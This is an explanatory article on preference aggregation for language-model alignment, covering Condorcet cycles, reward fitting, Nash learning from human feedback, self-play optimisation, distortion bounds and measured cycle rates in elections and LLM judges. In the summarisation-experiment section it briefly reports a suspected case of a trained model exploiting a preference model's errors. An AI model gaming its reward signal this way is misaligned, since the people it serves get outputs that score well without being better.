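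The fitted reward gives clarity a negative weight because R beats P and Q, and S beats all three, each by 60 to 40. To match these margins, R's reward must be well above those of P and Q and not too far below that of S. Length alone can't achieve this, because R is only slightly longer than P and Q and much shorter than S. R is also the least clear response, so a negative weight on clarity raises it further above P and Q. This brings the predictions for those two pairs closer to 60 per cent, which outweighs slightly worse predictions for the other four pairs, including the one on which everyone agrees. Both groups' own rankings come from rewards with a positive weight on clarity, so a suitable reward was available.

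Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible reward models. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy also found that suitable weights on the comparisons can bring the model's rankings back in line with unanimous preferences. These theorems prove that a reward model can rank two responses against a unanimous preference, but they don't show how often trained models do so.

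### What a finer representation can and cannot fix

A more detailed description of the responses lets a reward model distinguish more of them, but it may also expose a cycle that a coarser description hides. Dong and colleagues measure both effects. They split a reward's excess loss, which is its loss minus that of a model that knows every pairwise share, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost is the rest, which arises because the rewards don't match the shares that remain after those responses are merged.

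For the sixty voters, the best rewards give these average losses per comparison:

| Responses the reward model can distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0 | 0.034 |
| B from the other two | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| All three | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

When the reward model can't tell A from C, it effectively has only two responses to rank, and two responses can't form a cycle. Once it can distinguish all three, the entire excess loss is agreement cost. Finer distinctions between responses can't remove this loss, because the voters' collective preferences are circular.

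Dong and colleagues tested the division on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so they conclude that the most detailed representation can be worse than a simpler one. They find the same division for direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model without a separate reward model.

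Cycles alone do not explain the intermediate minimum. If a finer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, the reward model can still give equal rewards to the responses that the coarser one merged, so the best possible total cannot rise as detail increases. In the table it falls at each step. Incomplete fitting or limits on the rewards could produce a minimum in between. Dong and colleagues' lower bound on the excess loss does limit the rewards, covering only those whose predicted shares are no further from one half than the shares they should match. The best fit for the sixty voters falls outside this limit, since it predicts that 56.1 per cent prefer B to A and the limit for that pair is 55.

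## Training directly on pairwise preferences, 2023 to 2026

Developers can avoid fitting a reward by using the comparisons as the payoffs of Kreweras's game. The players are two language models that answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its response to the other's. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) turned this game into a training method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which they first circulated in 2023. They relied on von Neumann's minimax theorem and did not cite Kreweras or Fishburn. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and credited the idea to Kreweras's 1965 chapter.

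### A preference model in place of a reward model

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, y and z, and estimates the probability P(y ≻ z) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to z. Munos and colleagues make one by prompting a language model to choose the better of two texts and then training it on human comparisons.

A reward model gives each response one number, but a preference model has a separate output for each pair of responses, so its outputs can form a cycle. For Condorcet's sixty voters, a preference model could match the true vote share for every pair, whereas the fitted rewards missed each share by 11.1 percentage points.

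The choice of pairs also matters less. If the preference model learns every share exactly, the frequency of each pair in the data makes no difference. Munos and colleagues concede that with limited data, the model may still depend on which responses people compared. For example, if nobody compared A with C, the data contain no direct evidence that A loses to C.

The next step is the game. Let π(y) be the probability that a language model gives response y. The chance that a person prefers its response to one from a rival model π′ is

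P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(z) P(y ≻ z),

where the sum runs over every choice of y and z. NLHF looks for the π whose lowest value of P(π ≻ π′), over all rivals π′, is as high as possible. That value is one half, because a rival can always copy π.

Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no other restrictions. The same holds for several prompts if the model's response probabilities can vary independently from prompt to prompt.

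### What the penalty does to the lottery

In practice NLHF, like RLHF, penalises a model for drifting from a reference model π₀. The preference model is more reliable for responses like those in its training data, and developers may already know that the reference model is safe. With a penalty of strength τ, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, π₀) + τ KL(π′, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Both players use the same π, which satisfies

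π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π. This is the formula for RLHF with the reward replaced by a response's chance of beating the model's own output.

The penalty can change which response is most common. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, the sixty voters' equilibrium is:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% | 32% |
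| 0.1 | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| No penalty | 60% | 25% | 15% |

B comes first unless τ is below about 0.056. A strong penalty keeps the model close to an even mixture, and B does best against that mixture because it has the highest Borda score. So NLHF with a strong penalty can favour the same response as RLHF, even though NLHF's preference model contains the whole cycle.

### The update rule

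Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm that they call Nash-MD, after a standard technique named mirror descent. Each update has two steps. The algorithm first mixes the current model π with the reference model to form an opponent:

π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) π₀(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. It then raises the probability of responses that do well against this opponent:

new π(y) ∝ π̃(y) e^(η P(y ≻ π̃)).

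Suppose training on the sixty voters' preferences starts from an even mixture of A, B and C. Against an opponent drawn from that mixture, B wins 55 per cent of the time, A 48.9 per cent and C 46.1 per cent, counting a response as winning half the time against itself, so the model first moves towards B. Once B is common, A does better because it beats B. For example, against an opponent that gave B 80 per cent of the time and A and C 10 per cent each, A would have an expected margin of 3.8 votes and B only 1.8.

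With suitable step sizes, the divergence between the equilibrium and the model after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Nash-MD needs only the latest version of the model and the reference model. Many other methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past strategies approaches an equilibrium, and storing every past version of a language model would take a great deal of memory. Nash-MD's guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty τ shrinks. With τ = 0.01, the bound is 80,000/(T + 1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 800,000 updates. A model that must be close to the maximal lottery needs a small penalty, so it may need very long training.

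The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately. A language model has far too many possible responses for this, so training relies on samples. The current model writes a response y, the opponent writes z, and the training makes y more likely if

P(y ≻ z) − ½ − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The opponent also has to produce its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which gives a slightly different mixture from the one in the proof. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the practical version converges.

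### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On a test set, the preference model agreed with the human choice about 78 per cent of the time at its best, and the reward model about 76 per cent.

They then trained several smaller models to write summaries, for 10,000 steps each, all from the same starting model. These differed in the weight of the starting model in the opponent's mixture. At zero, the model plays against itself. At 100 per cent, it always plays against the starting model. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries, and its preferences were:

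| Trained model | Preferred to the starting model | Preferred to the RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| NLHF, weight 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| NLHF, weight 12.5% | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| NLHF, weight 25% | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| NLHF, weight 37.5% | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| NLHF, weight 50% | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| NLHF, weight 75% | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| NLHF, weight 100% | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The model that always played against the starting model did badly against the others. Munos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit the preference model's errors on that one opponent. A small share of the starting model in the mixture worked best.

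This is only modest evidence that NLHF beats RLHF. The figures have a margin of error of up to 2.3 points, so the results at weights of 0, 25 and 50 per cent are all compatible with a tie. The clearest win comes from the best of several settings, and no people judged the summaries. Munos and colleagues say they meant to show that the method can work, and that a fair comparison would also have to consider the quality of the preference and reward models.

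The experiment produced a small cycle. One variant, whose weights were a running average over its own training, beat the RLHF model 51.0 per cent of the time, the RLHF model beat the self-play model 51.1 per cent of the time, and the self-play model beat the variant 51.2 per cent of the time. All three results are within the margin of error, so the cycle may be due to chance.

### Self-play preference optimisation

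Swamy and colleagues prove that a game between two models requires training only one. Suppose both players start from the same strategy and use the same no-regret algorithm, one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Because the game is symmetric, they receive the same payoffs and make the same changes, so they stay identical and the second is unnecessary. The average of the strategies over all rounds approaches a maximal lottery.

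Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) has the current model produce several attempts, compares them in pairs, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on these rewards. The method can represent a cycle because a response's reward changes as the model changes.

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO with three actions and three groups of people. Each group preferred one action to another and was indifferent to the third, and the three preferences formed a cycle. The exact solution follows from the earlier formula for a cycle of three, and SPO came very close to it for groups of various sizes. A method that repeatedly refitted a reward model always settled on a single action. Refitting more often might in theory have produced the right mixture, but it made training unstable.

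The next test used a simulated four-legged robot that could walk in any direction. The comparison depended mostly on the direction in which the robot ended up. Each direction lost to those in a 45-degree slice ahead of it, so no direction was unbeaten. The rest of the comparison rewarded distance from the start, up to 10 units. Swamy and colleagues could not compute the exact solution, but by symmetry it should spread the robot's final positions evenly around a circle. During training, the robot's final position moved around full circles with an average radius of 10.

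In both tests, the mixture appeared only in the average over training. The three-action result is an average over a run of 50 million steps, and the robot moved from one direction to the next as training went on. A single version from such a run may strongly favour one response. The theorem, too, is about the average, but the practical form of SPO returns the single version that does best on validation data. Developers who want the lottery would need to keep several versions or use a method whose latest version converges.

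In other control tasks, the comparisons were generated from an ordinary reward, so no cycle was possible, and SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some comparisons at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Fitting a reward model averages out such errors, while SPO used each comparison directly.

### The cost of comparisons

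A reward model can score a response alone, but a preference model needs a second response to the same prompt. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations with a reward model and 28 with a preference model that compares every pair. In the robot tasks, SPO avoided much of this extra work by comparing each attempt with a stored queue of earlier ones. In one set of experiments, it used 1 million comparisons, while the reward-model method used 2.5 million. The queue method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable. Swamy and colleagues listed the need to sample at least twice per prompt as a limitation and did not test SPO on language models.

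### When the model cannot give every mixture

The argument so far assumes that the model can give any mixture of responses. A real model uses the same parameters for all its responses and prompts, so changing one probability may change others. The minimax theorem may then not apply, because it requires a set of strategies that includes every mixture of its members. For instance, if a model had to always give A, always give B or always give C, each option would lose to another and there would be no equilibrium.

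Even when an equilibrium exists and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, such limits can make NLHF and RLHF disagree. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. The second is the best, but the model must give the first twice as often as the second. It can mix these two in that proportion or always give the third. The mixture has the higher expected reward, 0.73 against 0.69, so RLHF chooses it. But people prefer the third response to a draw from the mixture 50.5 per cent of the time, so NLHF chooses the third. The methods disagree because the size of the second response's lead raises the mixture's expected reward, whereas NLHF counts only how often a response wins.

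### How much satisfaction can be lost

Neither method measures how satisfied people are with the responses. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far each can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers y to z with probability

σ(s(u(y) − u(z))),

where σ is the logistic function, u is the person's own utility and s measures how reliably people choose the response they like more. This applies the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately, so the population can still have a cycle.

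A method's distortion is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. The bounds assume unlimited data, and for large s they are approximately:

| Method | No limit on drifting | With a limit on drifting |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least s, at most a multiple of s² | At least exponential in s |
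| NLHF | s/2 | s/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | s/2 | s/2 |

When training limits how far a model can drift from its starting point, distortion is measured against the best model within the same limit. RLHF's distortion then has no upper bound if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently.

An example shows why no method can avoid distortion. Suppose s = 5 and there are many responses, one of which is special. Ten per cent of people have a utility of 1 for the special response and 0 for the rest. The other 90 per cent have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.044 for each of the rest. Every pairwise vote is a tie, because a small group with a strong preference balances a large group with a weak one. The average utility is 0.1 for the special response and 0.04 for any other. Since the special response can't be identified from the vote shares,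 any method will usually miss it and lose about 60 per cent of the achievable utility.

NLHF's guarantee follows from the fact that it never loses on average. For one person, the expected margin of a response with utility u over one with utility v is at most

(s/2)u − (2σ(s) − 1)v.

Now compare NLHF's response with one from the best possible model. NLHF's average margin is at least zero, so the average of this expression must also be at least zero. The best average utility divided by NLHF's is therefore at most

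(s/2)/(2σ(s) − 1).

This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5. It grows with s because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. Someone who chooses the better response almost every time does so whether the difference is large or moderate.

These results favour NLHF, particularly when the model must stay close to a reference model. But they measure each method on its worst population, and RLHF may do as well as NLHF or better on a typical one. They also assume that s is the same for everyone and that average utility is the right goal. Asking each person for more comparisons doesn't improve the lower bound for RLHF or NLHF. A method that links each person's answers might do better. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on people's utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is.

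### Responses that lose to all the others

A maximal lottery never picks an alternative outside the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. To see why, suppose a lottery p sometimes picks from outside this set. If p never picks from inside, any member of the set beats it. Otherwise, let q be the lottery we get by redrawing from p until the result is in the set. The lottery q ties with p on average when p's draw is inside the set and wins when it is outside, so q beats p. In both cases p is beaten, so it is not maximal.

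The argument holds whenever the players' payoffs are opposite and the majority's choice earns a positive payoff, so it also covers Kreweras's version, which ignores the size of majorities. Shi and co-authors examined in 2025 which payoffs keep NLHF within the Smith set. The penalty removes the guarantee, because every response the reference model can give keeps some probability. For example, the earlier alternative E loses to A, B and C by 31 to 29 each. The maximal lottery never picks E, but with τ = 0.01 and a reference model that gives all four alternatives equally often, the trained model gives E about 7 per cent of the time.

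In Pásztor and colleagues' Stackelberg method, one player, the leader, commits to a response, and the other, the follower, sees it and tries to write one that people prefer. The leader's best choice is the response whose worst defeat is smallest. With the sixty voters and no penalty, that response is B, which loses to A by 6 votes, while A's worst defeat is by 10 and C's is by 24. The leader therefore doesn't need a lottery, and its choice agrees with Condorcet's repair.

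The follower would replace B with A. If we asked it to improve on its own answer, it would replace A with C and then C with B, and so go round the cycle. The leader's choice can also lie outside the Smith set. If E is available, the leader picks it, because a defeat by 2 votes is smaller than the worst defeat of A, B or C. The follower would then replace E with something a majority prefers, so the method is safer if users receive the follower's response.

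### Do mixtures represent minorities?

Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF can preserve minority preferences because it mixes several responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Munos and colleagues also see mixing as a way to reflect diverse preferences. In their example, three groups each care about only one pair of responses. The first group prefers y₂ to y₁, the second prefers y₁ to y₃, and the third prefers y₃ to y₂. If the groups are nearly equal in size, NLHF gives each response about a third of the time, while RLHF picks only one.

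However, the probabilities don't give each group a share of the responses it wants. The probability of y₃ equals the first group's share of the population, although that group is indifferent between y₃ and each of the others. If the first group shrinks, y₃ becomes less likely, while y₂, which the group prefers to y₁, becomes more likely.

Minorities also get nothing when there is a Condorcet winner, since NLHF without a penalty then always gives that response. Even without a Condorcet winner, a large minority can get nothing. E is the favourite of 29 of the 60 voters, far more than any other alternative, yet the maximal lottery never picks it. NLHF can therefore preserve variety in a population without representing its minorities.

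Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which aims to give each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise shares set an upper limit on this number but do not reveal it. Only 25 of the sixty voters prefer A to C, so at most 25 can rank A first. The limits for B and C are 27 and 18. The method makes the probabilities proportional to these limits, which gives A 36 per cent, B 39 per cent and C 26 per cent. The true first-place shares are 38, 32 and 30 per cent.

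When E is also available, its limit is 29, and the method gives it a 29 per cent probability. This is better than zero but well below the 48 per cent of voters who rank E first, because the limits for A, B and C are much too high. The trade-off is that the method does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner wins. Kim and colleagues also offer a version that developers can adjust to favour the Condorcet winner more strongly.

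Another solution is to give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that services with user accounts already have some information about each user, such as their settings and past conversations. If half the users want one response and half want another, any single lottery between them satisfies people half the time on average, but a model given each user's group can satisfy everyone.

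Developers could run NLHF on each group separately if the groups didn't overlap, but someone who belongs to several groups can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination of groups separately would split the data too finely, since ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one model that no fixed lottery beats by much, on average, within any of the groups. Each group then gets the same distortion bound that NLHF guarantees only for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the limit on drifting allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

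Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF. The test was small. The method also works only for groups that developers have chosen in advance and can recognise when someone uses the model, so a minority they have not identified has no guarantee of its own.

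## What recorded votes and ratings show about how often cycles occur

No single reward can agree with every majority when the majorities form a cycle, so it matters how often cycles occur in practice. Most of the evidence comes from elections. Under impartial culture, a large electorate with five candidates has no Condorcet winner about a quarter of the time, but only roughly 1 per cent of recorded political elections lack one.

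### Ranked ballots

Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, reports a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Earlier research had found no such cycle in a large electorate. Most of the older cases Kurrild-Klitgaard lists come from legislatures. For instance, the political scientist William Riker argued that cycles probably occurred in the US Senate in 1911 and in the House of Representatives in 1956, but he had to reconstruct the members' preferences.

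In a 2014 review, Adrian Van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. He considered the question far from settled, largely because reliable data were scarce, according to *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025). The 9.4 per cent figure may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it has a cycle.

Ranked ballots are better evidence because they let us count every pairwise vote. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in three sets of elections and in polls from a free voting website:

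| Source | Contests | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

(The averages for online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner.) *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) gives a similar figure for political elections, with no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171.

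The two American cases are both cycles of three candidates. From their margins we can calculate the maximal lottery:

| Election | Majorities | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | Arab beats Gordon by 225, Gordon beats Worlobah by 73, Worlobah beats Arab by 15 | Worlobah 71.9%, Arab 23.3%, Gordon 4.8% |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Hutchinson beats Resnick by 299, Resnick beats Manigo by 557, Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46 | Hutchinson 61.8%, Manigo 33.1%, Resnick 5.1% |

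Worlobah and Hutchinson won the actual elections, which used instant-runoff voting. Condorcet's repair would also have elected Hutchinson, but in Minneapolis it would have elected Arab, who lost only to Worlobah, by 15 votes. Small changes in the votes would have removed either cycle. If eight of the roughly 10,000 voters in Minneapolis had preferred Arab to Worlobah instead of the reverse, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

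*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the Oakland contest as the first documented election without a Condorcet winner in which voters could rank every candidate. But many voters rank only one or two, and the paper assumes that they are indifferent among the rest. Some margins were as small as 15 or 46 votes, so a different assumption could change the result.

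### Ratings from 253 national elections

Few countries use ranked ballots in national elections, so Barbaro and Kurella used surveys. Respondents in 59 countries had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale after elections between 1996 and 2021. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings of 424,413 people into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference, and compared every pair of parties or candidates.

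They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential ones. The exception was Peru in 2011. To test whether that cycle could be a sampling accident, they drew 10,000 new samples, with replacement, from the Peruvian respondents. Of these samples, 73.9 per cent had no cycle. When they also weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, none of the samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 per cent.

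Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the other alternatives can form a cycle, so Barbaro and Kurella checked every group of three parties or candidates. Only 5 of the 8,099 groups (0.06 per cent) were cyclic, compared with 8.8 per cent under impartial culture.

Their explanation is that voters' preferences largely follow ideology. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale. Few electorates meet Black's condition exactly, but a cycle is unlikely if most voters come close. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three of the main parties: GroenLinks on the left, D66 in the centre and the VVD on the right.

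The majorities among these three were narrow. Of 938 respondents, 376 preferred the VVD to GroenLinks and 368 the reverse, while 342 preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 the reverse. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so a cycle would appear if both of the other majorities reversed. But only 50 of the 368 who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD also preferred the VVD to D66. A sample with more GroenLinks supporters would therefore usually show a larger lead for D66 over the VVD, so the two majorities are unlikely to reverse together even though both are narrow.

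### Ties and small groups

An election can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie rather than a cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) distinguishes the two in a collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. In 86 per cent of its elections, one alternative beats all the others. Another 8 per cent have no such winner but have an alternative that loses to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every alternative loses to at least one other, so there must be a cycle. For the city rankings, the shares are 37, 28 and 35 per cent.

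The 26.4 per cent for online polls therefore includes ties, which are common with so few voters. Andrew Myers, who runs the website, analysed 10,354 of its polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. The number of voters may not be the only reason for this decline, since large and small polls may also differ in their questions.

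The effect of the number of candidates is harder to isolate. More candidates mean more chances for a cycle, since five candidates form 10 groups of three and ten form 120. The online polls have more alternatives than the political elections, but they also have far fewer voters and no common ideological scale. Among the political elections, the Scottish ones have both the most candidates and the fewest voters, so either could explain their slightly higher rate of cycles.

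### Why a few answers can form a false cycle

Data on language models often consist of separate judgements of pairs of responses, with different people judging different pairs. If a fair coin decided every pair, 25 per cent of triples would be cyclic. A rate far below that shows that the judgements are not pure noise, but some cyclic triples can appear even when the population's majority preferences contain no cycles.

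Suppose 55 per cent of a population prefer A to B, 55 per cent prefer B to C and 59.9 per cent prefer A to C. These shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and contain no cycle. If we ask randomly chosen people about each pair separately and take the majority of their answers, the chance of finding a cycle is:

| Labels per pair | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% |
| 3 | 23.4% |
| 11 | 20.1% |
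| 101 | 3.9% |
| 1,001 | Less than 0.001% |

A small sample can also hide a real cycle. If the population held preferences in the same proportions as Condorcet's sixty voters, 11 labels per pair would reveal the cycle only about 42 per cent of the time. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter and colleagues, 2002) describes a sample as misrepresenting the population whenever the two have different majority preferences.

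With one label per pair, we can't determine the majority relation, because a single vote for A over B could come from a population where 90 per cent prefer A or one where 10 per cent do. Averaging over many triples does not solve the problem, because a population without a majority cycle can give circular answers more often than one with a cycle. The majorities of Condorcet's sixty voters form a cycle, and if we picked one of those voters at random for each pair, the answers would be circular 28.1 per cent of the time. In a population where 51 per cent prefer B to A, 75 per cent prefer B to C and 75 per cent prefer C to A, the majorities form the order BCA, but answers collected the same way would be circular 30.8 per cent of the time.

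Having one annotator judge all three pairs doesn't reveal a majority cycle either. If her preferences are consistent, her answers never form a cycle, even when the majorities in the population do.

### A test for a real cycle

Suppose we draw sixty annotators at random from a large population and get the same votes as Condorcet. The cycle among the sixty is certain, but we want to know whether the population has it too. For each majority, we calculate the chance of getting at least that many votes if the population were evenly split:

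| Majority | Votes | Chance if evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 33 of 60 | 26% |
| B over C | 42 of 60 | 0.1% |
| C over A | 35 of 60 | 12% |

All three chances must be below 5 per cent before we conclude that the population has the cycle. Here the largest is 26 per cent, so the votes are weak evidence for the cycle. The population could easily be tied between A and B or slightly prefer B, and then it would have no cycle.

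The test gives a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time. If the population does not have this cycle, at least one of the three majorities is tied or goes the other way, and that pair has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test. This is true whether the same people or different people judge the three pairs, as long as each pair's annotators are an independent random sample.

With 300 annotators and the same shares, A would beat B by 165 to 135. The largest of the three chances would be about 4.7 per cent, just low enough to accept the cycle. With 600 annotators, it would be 0.8 per cent. The narrowest majority determines how many labels we need, so confirming a cycle with a majority of 51 per cent would take thousands.

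Testing many triples requires a stricter threshold. Among 1,000 triples with no real cycle, a 5 per cent threshold could produce up to 50 false alarms on average. Researchers can also confirm an apparent cycle by retesting it with new annotators.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model in place of human annotators. A cycle in one model's answers is as difficult for a fitted reward to represent as a majority cycle among people.

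Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' responses in pairs. It saw each pair twice in each order, and they averaged the four results. They did this for four sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic or otherwise inconsistent with an order on 3.98 to 8.45 per cent of instructions, with the highest rate for three models of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.87 to 22.86 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. Both judges are now old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

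The order in which the judge sees the responses explains part of this. A judge that always preferred the first response would produce a cycle if it saw the pairs as A then B, B then C, and C then A. If the order of each pair were chosen at random, such a judge would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, the order changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. Order changed GPT-4-Turbo's preferences much less often, but the model gave inconsistent answers on some instructions where order made no difference, so order is not the only cause.

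Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the inconsistencies. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made inconsistencies more common, as did letting it declare ties. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from different prompts as limited.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, none of the 1,140 possible groups of three among the twenty models was cyclic. So a benchmark can rank models consistently even if the judge's preferences between responses to some individual prompts are circular. For RLHF, the rate of cycles on individual prompts matters more, because a reward model has to score responses to individual prompts.

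Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used Llama 3 models to judge responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated on several criteria. They found inconsistent preferences in 10.8 per cent of samples with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter judge. They varied the order of the responses, but these percentages do not show whether a judge would repeat its circular answers.

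If a judge repeats its cycles, carelessness is a less likely explanation, but the judge may not have a single circular preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can come from several competing orders. A model that switched randomly between the orders ABC, BCA and CAB would produce a cycle, as in Butler and Pogrebna's example. Averaging many pairwise answers would only make the cycle clearer, but asking the model many times for a full ranking could reveal the separate orders.

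### The missing data on human annotators

There appears to be no good measurement of how often annotators' majority preferences among a language model's responses form cycles. Liu and colleagues calculate the probability of cycles from assumed distributions of rankings, not from annotators' answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases from UltraFeedback, but it constructs the cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, A may be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. These cases can be used to test whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but not to estimate how common cycles are.

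The low rates of cycles in elections may not predict how often cycles occur in annotators' preferences between responses. Political parties often fit roughly on a line, while responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and the opinions they express. On factual questions, most annotators may agree on the best response, which makes a cycle unlikely, but questions of taste or politics may divide them in several ways at once.

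Existing preference data is often insufficient to measure how frequently majority cycles occur. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, it has no triples to test. If it has more responses but only one label per pair, we can't tell a majority cycle from disagreement between individual annotators. Pooling labels from different prompts would provide more votes, but it could hide cycles that occur on single prompts, as averaging did with GPT-4-Turbo.

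A suitable study would start with a random sample of prompts and at least three responses to each. For every prompt, several hundred people drawn from the relevant population would compare every pair of responses, presented in random order. Some would answer the same questions again later, to measure how consistent their answers are. The researchers would publish each person's answers along with the totals, so that others could resample the answers as Barbaro and Kurella did.

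With 200 prompts, three responses per prompt and 300 people per prompt, this would take 180,000 comparisons, about twice the number that Munos and colleagues used in their summarisation experiment. Researchers could save money by collecting a few labels for many triples and then having new annotators label only the triples that look cyclic. This would find examples of real cycles but underestimate their frequency, because a first round with 11 labels per pair would miss a cycle like the one among Condorcet's voters more than half the time.
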